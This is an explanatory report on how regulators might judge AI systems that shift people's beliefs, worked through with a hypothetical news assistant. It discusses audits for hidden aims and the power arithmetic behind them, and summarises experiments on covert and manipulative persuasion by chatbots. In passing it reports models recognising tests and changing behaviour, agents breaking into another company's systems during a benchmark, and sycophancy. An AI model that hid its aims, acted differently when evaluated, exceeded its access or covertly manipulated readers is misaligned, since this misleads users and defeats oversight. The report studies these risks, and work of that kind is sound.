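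This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even for making sense to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was taking a test but didn't say so. If a description for the news assistant mentioned keeping a reader anxious, that would be a valuable lead, but the inspector would need to confirm it another way before accusing anyone.

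Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim for a complete account of how their mechanisms produce behaviour. This proved difficult, and Lindsey says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Turning internal activity into text has been easier, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

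*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic about using these tools to demonstrate misalignment but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little". A regulator could therefore use a well-supported reading of the assistant's internal activity to help prove a breach, but should be wary of treating a reading that found nothing as grounds for certifying the assistant.

The inspector also needs access to the right model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. To find out why the news assistant favoured crime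 stories in March, an inspector would need the March version, so a rule would have to require companies to keep old versions usable.

### Behaviour when the goal is already met

An inspector who can't look inside the model can still run Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, by giving the assistant readers who are already alarmed. She needs enough runs to distinguish a change in behaviour from chance variation. Suppose the assistant chooses an average of four crime stories for ordinary readers and three for alarmed readers, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for each group. About 36 runs with each kind of reader would give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If the difference were only a fifth of a story, she would need about 900 runs of each kind. That many runs is practical if the publisher lets her run the assistant freely, but not if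 she has to wait for one selection each morning.

The results could mislead the inspector if the assistant recognised the test and changed its behaviour. AISI reports that leading models are increasingly able to do this, and that experts disagree about how much staged tests can reveal. She can partly avoid this problem by examining the assistant's past selections. If it favours crime stories on most mornings but chooses fewer when the whole city has already heard about a murder, she has some evidence that it aims to cause alarm. She would have to compare mornings with similar amounts of crime news and rule out that the assistant was merely avoiding repetition.

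### Planting an aim to test the auditors

Researchers can test how reliable an audit is by training a model to have a particular hidden aim and checking whether auditors find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test, in which AI agents had to carry out an entire investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's internal activations did better than the comparison agents, and could succeed even without seeing the training data that had made the model misbehave. This is encouraging for outside inspectors, who may not be able to get a developer's training data, though they would still need access to the activations.

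An aim planted by researchers may be easier to find than one a model picked up by itself. Auditors also need practice on models with no hidden aim, to learn how often they would accuse an innocent publisher. Suppose an audit correctly flags 80% of news assistants that aim to worry readers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 100 out of 1,000 assistants have the aim, the audit will flag 80 of them and 45 innocent ones, so 64% of the flags will be correct. If only 20 have the aim, it will flag 16 of them and 49 innocent ones, so about three-quarters of the flags will be wrong. Such an audit could help a regulator decide whom to investigate but would be a poor basis for fines.

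Nobody yet has figures like these for audits of what an AI system aims to make readers believe. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many methods of monitoring AI are new and that researchers know little about how well they work.

### Inferring intent from conduct

Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that the law's usual tests fail for opaque systems. To establish intent, a court asks what someone meant to do or foresaw. A black-box system can't reliably explain its decisions, and its builders may not have been able to predict them, so its conduct reveals little about what the builders intended. If a publisher says that it asked its assistant only to increase return visits and doesn't know why the assistant favors burglary stories, the court may be unable to tell whether the publisher is being honest.

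Courts already judge intent without being able to look inside a defendant's mind. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) point out in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* that lawyers and philosophers have long inferred intent from observable conduct, using signs such as foresight and persistence. A court could look for similar signs in the behaviour of software.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using a system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of how much care people took. Their approach does not treat AI as a legal person. They would then map the causes of a harm and divide responsibility among the developer, those who adapted the system, the company that deployed it and the user.

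In their main example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further AI agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user neither requested nor supervised the copying, and nobody can sue the software. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to trace the system's behaviour to the human choices that shaped it. They cite a precedent in Roman law, under which enslaved people had no legal personality but could trade with a fund granted by their master. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, and liable for others only up to the value of the fund. Similarly, the news assistant's publisher might be fully liable for a slant it had requested and partly liable for one that developed as the assistant pursued return visits.

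Conduct is weaker evidence of intent when the defendant is a machine. Jurors can draw on what they know about why people stab each other to infer a person's intent in a stabbing, but nobody has comparable experience of why software chooses burglary stories. As the points example showed, an assistant that aims to alarm readers and one that alarms them as a side effect can choose the same stories. A court would need to see how the assistant's choices changed with circumstances, which the behavioural test measures. Evidence about safety features bears more on whether the publisher was careless than on whether it meant to change anyone's beliefs. A court that relied on this evidence would be moving from an intent-based standard towards a negligence standard.

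Chiappetta and Mahari propose to measure *functional intentionality*, the degree to which a system behaves as though it had intentions. Evaluators give the system a score from 0 to 4 for each of five qualities:

- purpose, or working towards a stable objective
- foresight of later consequences
- volition, or starting actions without a prompt
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan despite interruptions
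- coherence between its means and its ends

The average places a system at one of five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and level 4 begins at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that a system that drafts and revises commercial contracts might score about 3.0, which would put it at level 3. They would then require a lawyer to approve important clauses.

If the news assistant scored 4 for purpose, 2 for foresight, 1 for volition, 3 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence, its average would be 2.6, or level 2. The score measures how strongly a system seems to pursue goals without identifying them, so an assistant that steadily tried to help readers understand the news could get the same score as one that steadily tried to frighten them. Averaging is also a problem because a system with no foresight could score 4 for everything else and reach 3.2, or level 3. It would count as highly intentional even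 though it couldn't anticipate any effect on readers.

Chiappetta and Mahari describe their test as a proposal that still needs validation. They don't yet know whether different evaluators would give the same scores, and they acknowledge that systems might behave differently when they are being evaluated. Even so, a regulator could use the scores to decide which systems to examine more closely.

Developers could also use the scores to guide design, since limiting a system's memory or how far ahead it plans can lower them. A regulator might, for instance, prohibit the news assistant from remembering individual readers from one morning to the next. An inspector could check this much more easily than she could establish why the assistant chose four crime stories. But the restriction would not remove an aim the assistant had already acquired. If it learned in training that frightened readers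 come back, it could act on that without remembering any of them.

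## Measuring the effects of a system on beliefs

An inspector can find out whether the news assistant worries its readers without knowing why it chose four crime stories. She recruits people who have never used it, then randomly gives half of them the assistant and the other half a baseline, such as a neutral summary of the same hundred stories. After six months, she surveys everyone. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should start out similar on average in age, politics, fear of crime and even traits nobody measured. If the assistant's readers end up more worried than the others, by more than chance could easily explain, the assistant caused the difference.

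She needs a lot of readers for this, but she doesn't need the model's internal activity, its written reasoning or the publisher's emails. Not needing them is the main advantage of an effect-based standard when the system is opaque.

### How many readers a test needs

People's beliefs differ widely for reasons unrelated to the assistant, which makes a small shift hard to detect. Suppose answers on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, so roughly two-thirds of readers fall within 25 points of the average. With *n* readers in each group, the gap between the two averages has a typical chance error, or standard error, of 25 × √(2/*n*) points.

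Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, known as 80% power. To keep false alarms to 5%, they ignore any gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors. For four experiments in five to clear that threshold, the true shift has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all. Solving for *n* gives

*n = 2 × 2.8² × 25² ÷ shift²*

| Shift to detect | Readers needed in each group |
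|---|---|
| 8 points | about 150 |
| 5 points | about 390 |
| 1 point | about 9,800 |
| 0.1 points | about 980,000 |

Detecting a shift one-tenth the size requires a hundred times as many readers. If the assistant moves its readers by a tenth of a point every morning, a test of a single day's news would need two million readers to detect the shift, and few publishers can spare that many. After eighty days the shifts add up to eight points, and 300 readers in total are enough to detect them.

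Enforcing a limit can take more readers than detecting a shift. If the limit is five points and the assistant shifts beliefs by six, the inspector has to detect a one-point difference, which takes 9,800 readers in each group. With 390 in each group, a measured shift of six points would have a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 points. A rule therefore has to assign the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove a breach, small publishers will seldom be found in breach, but if the publisher must prove compliance, one with a few hundred readers may be unable to show that a harmless assistant complies.

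Asking readers the same question before the trial reduces the number of readers the test needs. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier answers account for 64% of the variation in the later ones, and about 3,500 readers per group are enough instead of 9,800. But an inspector who wants to detect a one-point shift in each of twenty separate groups of readers needs twenty times as many people. If the assistant has no effect on anyone, she also has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, unless she raises the threshold for reporting a shift.

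### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

In nine experiments published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements.

About a third of the participants then discussed the question with a model instructed to win them over to one side using manipulative cues. Another third talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive them, but no instructions to manipulate them. The rest turned over cards with written information. Everyone then gave a second rating and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

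In the policy experiments, an AI judge searched the model's replies for eight cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal. For people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards, the table shows the share who changed sides. For the others, it shows the share who strengthened their view.

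| Outcome | Orders to manipulate | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On public policy, the model's rate of cues more than tripled when it was ordered to manipulate people, but no outcome changed significantly. In finance, the orders made the model significantly better at strengthening people's existing preference for a fund, but not at reversing it. In health, the model with orders changed more minds than either the cards or the model without orders. The model without orders was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences.

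Each set of cards favoured one option, as the AI did, so the experiments compare advocacy by an AI with advocacy on paper. They can't show how far either moved people from where a balanced account would have left them. The health cards, which were written to look like reviews from focus groups, were also unusually persuasive, so the health results don't mean that talking to an AI put people off. An inspector who used a similarly one-sided baseline for the news assistant would be comparing it with another source that favoured crime stories, and she might find no shift.

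The outcome measures are also too crude for an effect-based standard. Participants counted as changing sides only if they crossed 50, and as strengthening a view only if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, so someone who went from 10 to 45 counted as unmoved.

A developer might prefer to count attempts at manipulation instead of measuring effects, because it can do so before release and without recruiting participants. Akbulut and colleagues point out that this could work if attempts strongly predicted effects, but they found mixed results. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

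Counts of attempts can also be imprecise. The AI judge classified 95% of clear examples correctly, but only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult. A news assistant could also steer beliefs by choosing among headlines other people wrote, without producing any cues of its own to count. A high count could still help show intent under an intent-based standard, but a regulator can learn very little from a low count about whether beliefs changed.

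### What makes an AI persuasive

The number of factual claims an AI makes seems to be a better guide to its effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Models told to argue from facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

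Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Later training by developers could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. Under a ten-point limit, the older version would have complied and the newer one would not. An audit therefore applies only to the version tested, and the inspector would have to repeat it after each substantial update.

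Hackenburg and colleagues also took a small model that anyone can download and made it about as persuasive as a much larger one. They trained another model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change someone's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. A regulator who tested only the largest companies' products would miss systems like this.

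The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the falsehoods may not have caused the persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one given the ordinary instruction to use information. If so, a ban on false statements would make these systems more accurate but not much less persuasive.

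Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so a news assistant that only displays stories may have less influence than one that discusses them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. The models tested all date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be more persuasive.

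### Experiments on feeds people already use

Experiments like these pay people to hold a conversation about politics. People using a system at home can skim the news, ignore it or close the app, so experiments on deployed systems matter.

For three months during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) describes the results. One experiment showed users the newest posts first instead of using the personalised ranking. Facebook users saw 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other main attitudes didn't change significantly. Reducing content from politically like-minded sources also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

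Another experiment removed reshared posts from participants' feeds. Their attitudes again did not change, but they ended up knowing less about the news, which an inspector who asked only about opinions would have missed.

In a related study, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political advertisements for some of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the same election. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. This doesn't rule out a small effect. If they removed political advertisements for half the Facebook users, then by the arithmetic above, the experiment could reliably detect a shift of about 0.7 points, but not one of 0.1 points.

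These experiments altered feeds that people had already used for years. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues tested switching the algorithm both on and off, and only switching it on had an effect. The evidence for that effect comes from the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed, about a quarter of the 4,965 in the sample. Switching the algorithm on moved their score on an index of attitudes to policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If the standard deviation were 25 points, that would be a shift of three points, which a five-point limit would permit.

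The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly moving, but the sample is too small to be sure. If half the users didn't move at all, the other half moved by six points on average, which would exceed a five-point limit that applied to each group. Participants' party loyalties and their dislike of the other party also didn't change.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

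*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment on a chatbot with a hidden aim. The researchers built a chat service, and 3,160 people in three US states spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

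The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. With a standard deviation of 25, those effects would be 0.85 points and 9 points. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have gained about 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21.

An operator who gave those covert instructions would have broken an intent-based standard but not one that limits the average shift to five points. The evidence that the covert campaign had any effect is weak, since the margin of error includes zero, but the difference between its effect and that of the open conversation is much too large to be chance.

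The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of its conversations with people in the covert group, and 40% of those people never encountered the subject. Persuasion was also weak when the subject did come up. Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the chatbot's argument, which is twice the average for everyone but still far below the effect of the open conversation.

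Readers ask the news assistant for stories every morning, so it doesn't have to wait for a chance to steer them. Velez and colleagues' service also had a daily digest, and they added an economics story to it to get people talking about money. But they showed every group the same story, so the experiment doesn't test steering by choosing the news. They suggest that an operator who used biased sources, or trained the model to persuade, might have a larger effect than their restrained instructions did.

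Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A publisher that steers its readers may therefore lose some of them, though the differences were only slightly more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Answers, actions and fading

All these experiments measure beliefs through survey answers. People who have just argued with a chatbot may give the answer they think the researchers want, and the form of the question can create changes of its own. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, participants couldn't set the slider to 50, so that they had to take a side. Someone with no opinion would have had to choose 49 or 51, and moving from one to the other would have counted as changing sides. Participants also sometimes moved away from the AI's position because they had misread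 which side it was on.

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, using real petitions. In the second, a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the strategies that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Of the eight strategies tested, arguing from information was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign.

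The experiments could have missed a moderate link between attitudes and actions, because one had only eight strategies and the other only fifteen combinations of model and prompt. If the link is weak, a plausible reason is that the AI changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't support the petition and increased signing mostly among people who already did. The news assistant might likewise get readers who already fear crime to turn out and vote for the police tax without changing their answers to a survey about crime, so a limit on belief shifts wouldn't apply.

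The date of the survey can also determine whether an operator passes. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation remained after a month. An eight-point shift that faded at that rate would be about three points by then, so under a limit between those two figures, the operator would fail a test given immediately and pass one given a month later. A regulator therefore has to decide which date matters for a system that people use once. The decision is easier for a daily news assistant, because readers keep using it and the relevant figure is the level at which the shift settles as new stories offset the fading.

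### When readers influence one another

Random assignment measures the whole effect only if the system doesn't influence the comparison group, but readers can spread its influence to that group by talking to their neighbours. Suppose the assistant makes its readers eight points more worried, and their conversations make people who don't use it two points more worried. The experiment will show a shift of six points, although both groups are more worried than they would have been without the assistant. The more widely people use the assistant, the more the experiment understates its effect.

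An inspector can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns instead of individuals, so that most neighbours are in the same group. She then needs many more people, because residents of a town tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of people chosen separately. If she surveys 1,000 people in each town and differences between towns account for 1% of the variation in beliefs, she needs about eleven times as many people. Detecting a one-point shift would take 108 towns in each group, instead of 9,800 individuals in each group.

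Even towns share national television and politicians. If the assistant changed what ministers said about crime, people in every town would hear it, and comparing towns would not reveal the effect.

The effects in one country may not carry over to another. Across all three subjects, Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, which were often similar to each other. A publisher shouldn't be able to clear its assistant for every country with a single trial in the one whose readers' beliefs are hardest to change.

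### Access, consent and privacy

An inspector can measure a system's effects without examining its internals, but someone has to control which users get it. The academics in the 2020 studies depended on Meta for that. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and couldn't censor the findings, and the academics had final say over what they wrote. Gauthier and colleagues needed no such agreement, because X let users choose their own feed and the researchers could pay them to keep to one. But X could remove that setting. The researchers also had to rely on participants to comply, and about 85% said they mostly or always did.

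The news assistant has no such setting, but a regulator could require the publisher to give a random 1% of new readers the neutral summary. With a million new readers, the comparison group would have 10,000 people, and the inspector could detect an average shift of about 0.7 points if she surveyed everyone. The publisher must not know which readers she will survey, because it could show them a calmer selection.

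An inspector who tests a suspected harm on volunteers would expose half of them to it. Akbulut and colleagues limited this danger by inventing the funds and supplements and explaining the deception afterwards. But results from a trial with nothing real at stake may apply less well to real decisions. Withholding the assistant from some new readers avoids part of the problem, since the others get only what the publisher would have given them anyway.

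Asking for consent can also change the result. Velez and colleagues' participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary. If so, the trial would understate the effect on unsuspecting readers.

Measuring beliefs also creates a record of who believes what. A publisher that wanted to frighten its readers could use a file showing how each reader's fear of crime responds to particular stories. In the 2020 studies, the academics received data on all US users only in aggregate. An inspector who needs individual answers could have each reader's phone add a random number to the answer before sending it. If the added noise had a standard deviation of 25, nobody could learn much from one answer, but the average would still be right. The inspector would then need twice as many readers, or 19,600 in each group, to detect a one-point shift.

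### Simulated readers

Using AI models to simulate readers would avoid most of these problems. The models need no payment or consent, and an inspector could run a million of them through six months of news. The results would be meaningful only if the simulated readers changed their minds much as people do.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three subjects before and after reading Reddit comments. Six AI models then predicted each person's final view. When given the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no significant bias in either direction on average, but their average errors for individuals ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 of a step on a five-step scale.

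The simulated readers also made small changes to their views more often than people, who often kept their original view but sometimes changed it a lot. The models failed to predict someone's final view when they had to infer the starting view from age, personality and similar details. This is a serious weakness for testing the news assistant, whose influence builds up over months, because each simulated morning would start from beliefs that the model had produced the day before. Pohl and colleagues warn that such simulations can drift away from reality.

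The choice of simulated listener can change which system looks more dangerous. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that an ordinary language model simulating a listener responded too readily to a crude persuader, while a simulation with an explicit model of the listener's beliefs did not. Changing the simulated listener also changed how leading AI models ranked as persuaders. A publisher free to choose its own simulated listeners could pick those whose beliefs its assistant changes least.

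Simulated participants can also change how the system behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with AI models, the share of replies containing manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the system was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was given only a covert goal. Part of the increase may come from more aggressive instructions, which researchers are freer to use when no real person is taking part.

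Researchers usually check a simulation by testing whether it reproduces the results of an experiment with people, an approach that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls "validate-then-simulate". For the news assistant, that means running at least one human trial first, and repeating it when the assistant or its readers change enough that the simulation may no longer match how people respond. Between trials, an inspector could use simulated readers to decide which versions to test on people next, but she couldn't treat a small shift in the simulated readers' beliefs as proof that the publisher had kept within the limit.

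## Belief changes that nobody aimed at

Suppose a randomised trial finds that the news assistant makes its readers eight points more worried about crime. An audit then finds no sign that anyone at the publisher or the developer wanted this, or that the assistant gained anything from readers' worry. The assistant chose four crime stories a day because readers found them useful. The publisher has broken an effect-based standard with a five-point limit, but not an intent-based one, because the added worry is a side effect.

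If AI systems that don't aim to change beliefs rarely changed them much, excusing side effects would do little harm. One way to test this is to remove the aim of changing beliefs from a system, keep everything else the same, and measure how much people's beliefs still change.

### Removing the aim and nothing else

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, devised a training method for this. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by acting on it deliberately. Political beliefs may be an example, since a designer may have no defensible ranking of readers' views to reward. Under their method, the designer of the news assistant would

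1. mark readers' beliefs as delicate
2. choose a default course of action and predict what readers would believe if the assistant followed it
3. score each possible selection of stories by its predicted results, but with the default beliefs in place of those the selection would really cause
4. train the assistant to get the highest score.

Let *a* be an action, *Z(a)* the beliefs it leads to and *U* the score. Ordinary training maximizes *U(a, Z(a))*. Training on a *path-specific objective* maximizes *U(a, Z(d))* instead, where *d* is the default action. The assistant can still raise its score in other ways, such as saving readers time, but it no longer has a control incentive over their beliefs.

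In the simplest test of the method, which doesn't involve beliefs, an agent earns a reward for reaching an ice cream. The long path is always open, but the ice cream melts on the way, so the reward is only 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push him into the river, which earns nothing in itself. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short path because it earns more. Farquhar and colleagues trained another agent by treating the person's position as delicate and scoring every action as if he were still on the path. This agent earns nothing from the short path even if it pushes him, so it has no reason to push him and takes the long path.

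This agent hasn't learned to protect the person. If he falls into the river by accident, it takes the short path and collects the reward of 10. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed him in by mistake and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

The method would work on the news assistant that gained 3 points from alarmed readers. If the default is a balanced selection that alarms nobody, the slanted selection loses those 3 points and scores 7 to the balanced one's 8, so the assistant stops slanting the news. In the version where alarm was worth nothing, the slanted selection won by 9 to 8 on usefulness alone. The method changes neither score, so the assistant keeps slanting the news and its readers become just as alarmed.

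Even this way of removing an aim needs a baseline, because somebody has to choose the default beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using the beliefs that would follow from a policy the designer trusts, a rule for how beliefs usually develop, or beliefs as they are now. These resemble the neutral-AI, no-AI and earlier-belief baselines of an effect-based standard. Suppose calm readers get 8 points of use from a balanced selection and 7 from a slanted one, while worried readers get 6 from the balanced selection and 9 from the slanted one. Suppose also that an earlier version of the assistant has already worried everyone. If the designer uses today's beliefs as the default, the slanted selection scores higher, 9 to 6, and readers stay worried. If she uses what they would believe after a year of neutral summaries, the balanced selection scores higher, 8 to 7.

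The designer also has to predict how readers' beliefs respond to the news. Beyond a single step, experiments can't isolate the effects the method needs, so she has to compute them in a simulation or make further assumptions. A poor estimate would still remove the incentive to change beliefs, but the assistant might choose stories badly suited to its real readers.

### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on simulated recommenders serving ten types of user. A recommender earned a point whenever a user clicked the article it showed. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users became more interested in the subjects they saw. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but left the recommender free to get users to come back more often.

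Removing a recommender's incentive to change users' interests slowed the drift in those interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some, because users grew to like what they were shown. An accurate recommender also tends to show people the same subject repeatedly, which changes their interests faster whether or not the recommender has an incentive to change them.

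The simulation shows that removing an aim from a system makes it safe only if the things the system affects can withstand its ordinary behaviour. It can't show how much real readers' interests drift, because it assumes that seeing a subject makes people more interested in it.

### Are political beliefs stable?

Farquhar and colleagues call a belief, or a population's set of beliefs, *stable* if actions that don't aim at it are unlikely to disturb it badly. They compare a delicate but stable thing to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. One example can prove that a belief isn't stable, but proving that it is stable is much harder. Stability is also a matter of degree.

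Political beliefs may be hard to change unintentionally. Most people can think critically, and parties, newspapers and relatives already push them in different directions. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram support this view, since large changes to people's feeds had no measurable effect on their main political attitudes.

Beliefs that withstand many conflicting influences may not withstand one that always points the same way. Suppose a hundred independent sources each push a reader by a tenth of a point in a random direction. The net push will typically be about one point. If one assistant instead pushes the reader by a tenth of a point in the same direction on a hundred mornings, the total is ten points. Farquhar and colleagues describe another way that beliefs could become unstable. The material that someone finds most interesting, given their present view of the world, might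 also be the material that would radicalise them. If so, a recommender optimised only to interest them would radicalise them too.

Mastrorocco and Minale found that older Italian viewers became less concerned about crime after digital television arrived, which is also evidence against the idea that political beliefs are stable. Beliefs about how common crime is may be less stable than party loyalty, because few people can check them except through the news. A rule that excused side effects on the grounds that political beliefs are stable would need evidence for each kind of belief.

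A population's opinions can also be less stable than those of its members. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their voice and meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions expressed. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to every subject tested except atheism, even among edits that left the writer on the same side. Models from different companies had largely similar biases, so switching between them might not cancel the effect.

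Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled a network in which people average their original opinions with the edited opinions of others. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the long-run shift in average opinion is the AI's one-off bias multiplied by

*(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))*

Here *λ* is the weight people give to their original opinions, and *m* is how much of an opinion survives the AI's editing. With *m* at 0.9 and *λ* at 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.9, so the network slightly weakens the bias. Lowering *λ* to 0.1 raises the multiplier to 4.7. In simulations on real social networks, the shift was up to 8.9 times the original bias. Nobody has measured this amplification among real people, but these results suggest that an editing tool with a slight, unintended slant could shift opinions more than tests on individual users would indicate.

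### Writing assistants

Experiments on writing assistants show that biased suggestions can change what people think. Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.

A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in March 2026, covered 2,582 people in two experiments, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing while a model suggested phrases in favour of it. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided, or about 12 points on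 a scale from 0 to 100. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

The second experiment recorded participants' views weeks in advance and used subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. Views again moved towards the position the model's suggestions favoured, and warning people about the bias made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. People affected by an accidental slant are therefore unlikely to complain about it.

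Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of an opinionated writing assistant, accepted only ideas they agreed with. But they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented, just as the news assistant's readers can judge only the ten stories they see.

The researchers in these experiments created the bias deliberately, and probably made it stronger than most accidental biases. But the participants responded to the words on the screen, so the same words would presumably have had the same effect if the bias had been accidental.

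### Evidence that fits the reader's guess

An assistant can also affect beliefs by agreeing with people. Language models tend to affirm what a user already thinks, which researchers call *sycophancy*. The Transmitter describes a March 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the sycophantic answers more and often called the models "objective" or "fair".

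Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what happens to a perfectly rational person who doesn't know that the evidence she sees depends on her guess. Suppose a hundred readers each think there is a 60% chance that burglary is rising. Each tells the assistant a guess, and the guesses are split in proportion to that belief, so 60 say burglary is rising and 40 say it is flat. If burglary were rising, 80% of true burglary stories would be alarming, compared with 20% if it were flat. The assistant gives each reader the stories that would be typical if that reader's guess were right.

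A reader who guessed that burglary is rising sees about eight alarming stories out of ten. If she takes them as a fair sample, Bayes' rule raises her belief from 60% to more than 99.9%. A reader who guessed that burglary is flat becomes almost as sure that it is flat. The average belief of the hundred readers stays at about 60% whether or not burglary is rising, because the stories they saw depended on their guesses and not on the facts. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result that the average stays the same while each person becomes more and more confident.

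The researchers tested this with 557 people playing a number game. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. A narrower guess, such as "numbers that go up by two", also fits. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence, and the researchers varied how it chose that sequence.

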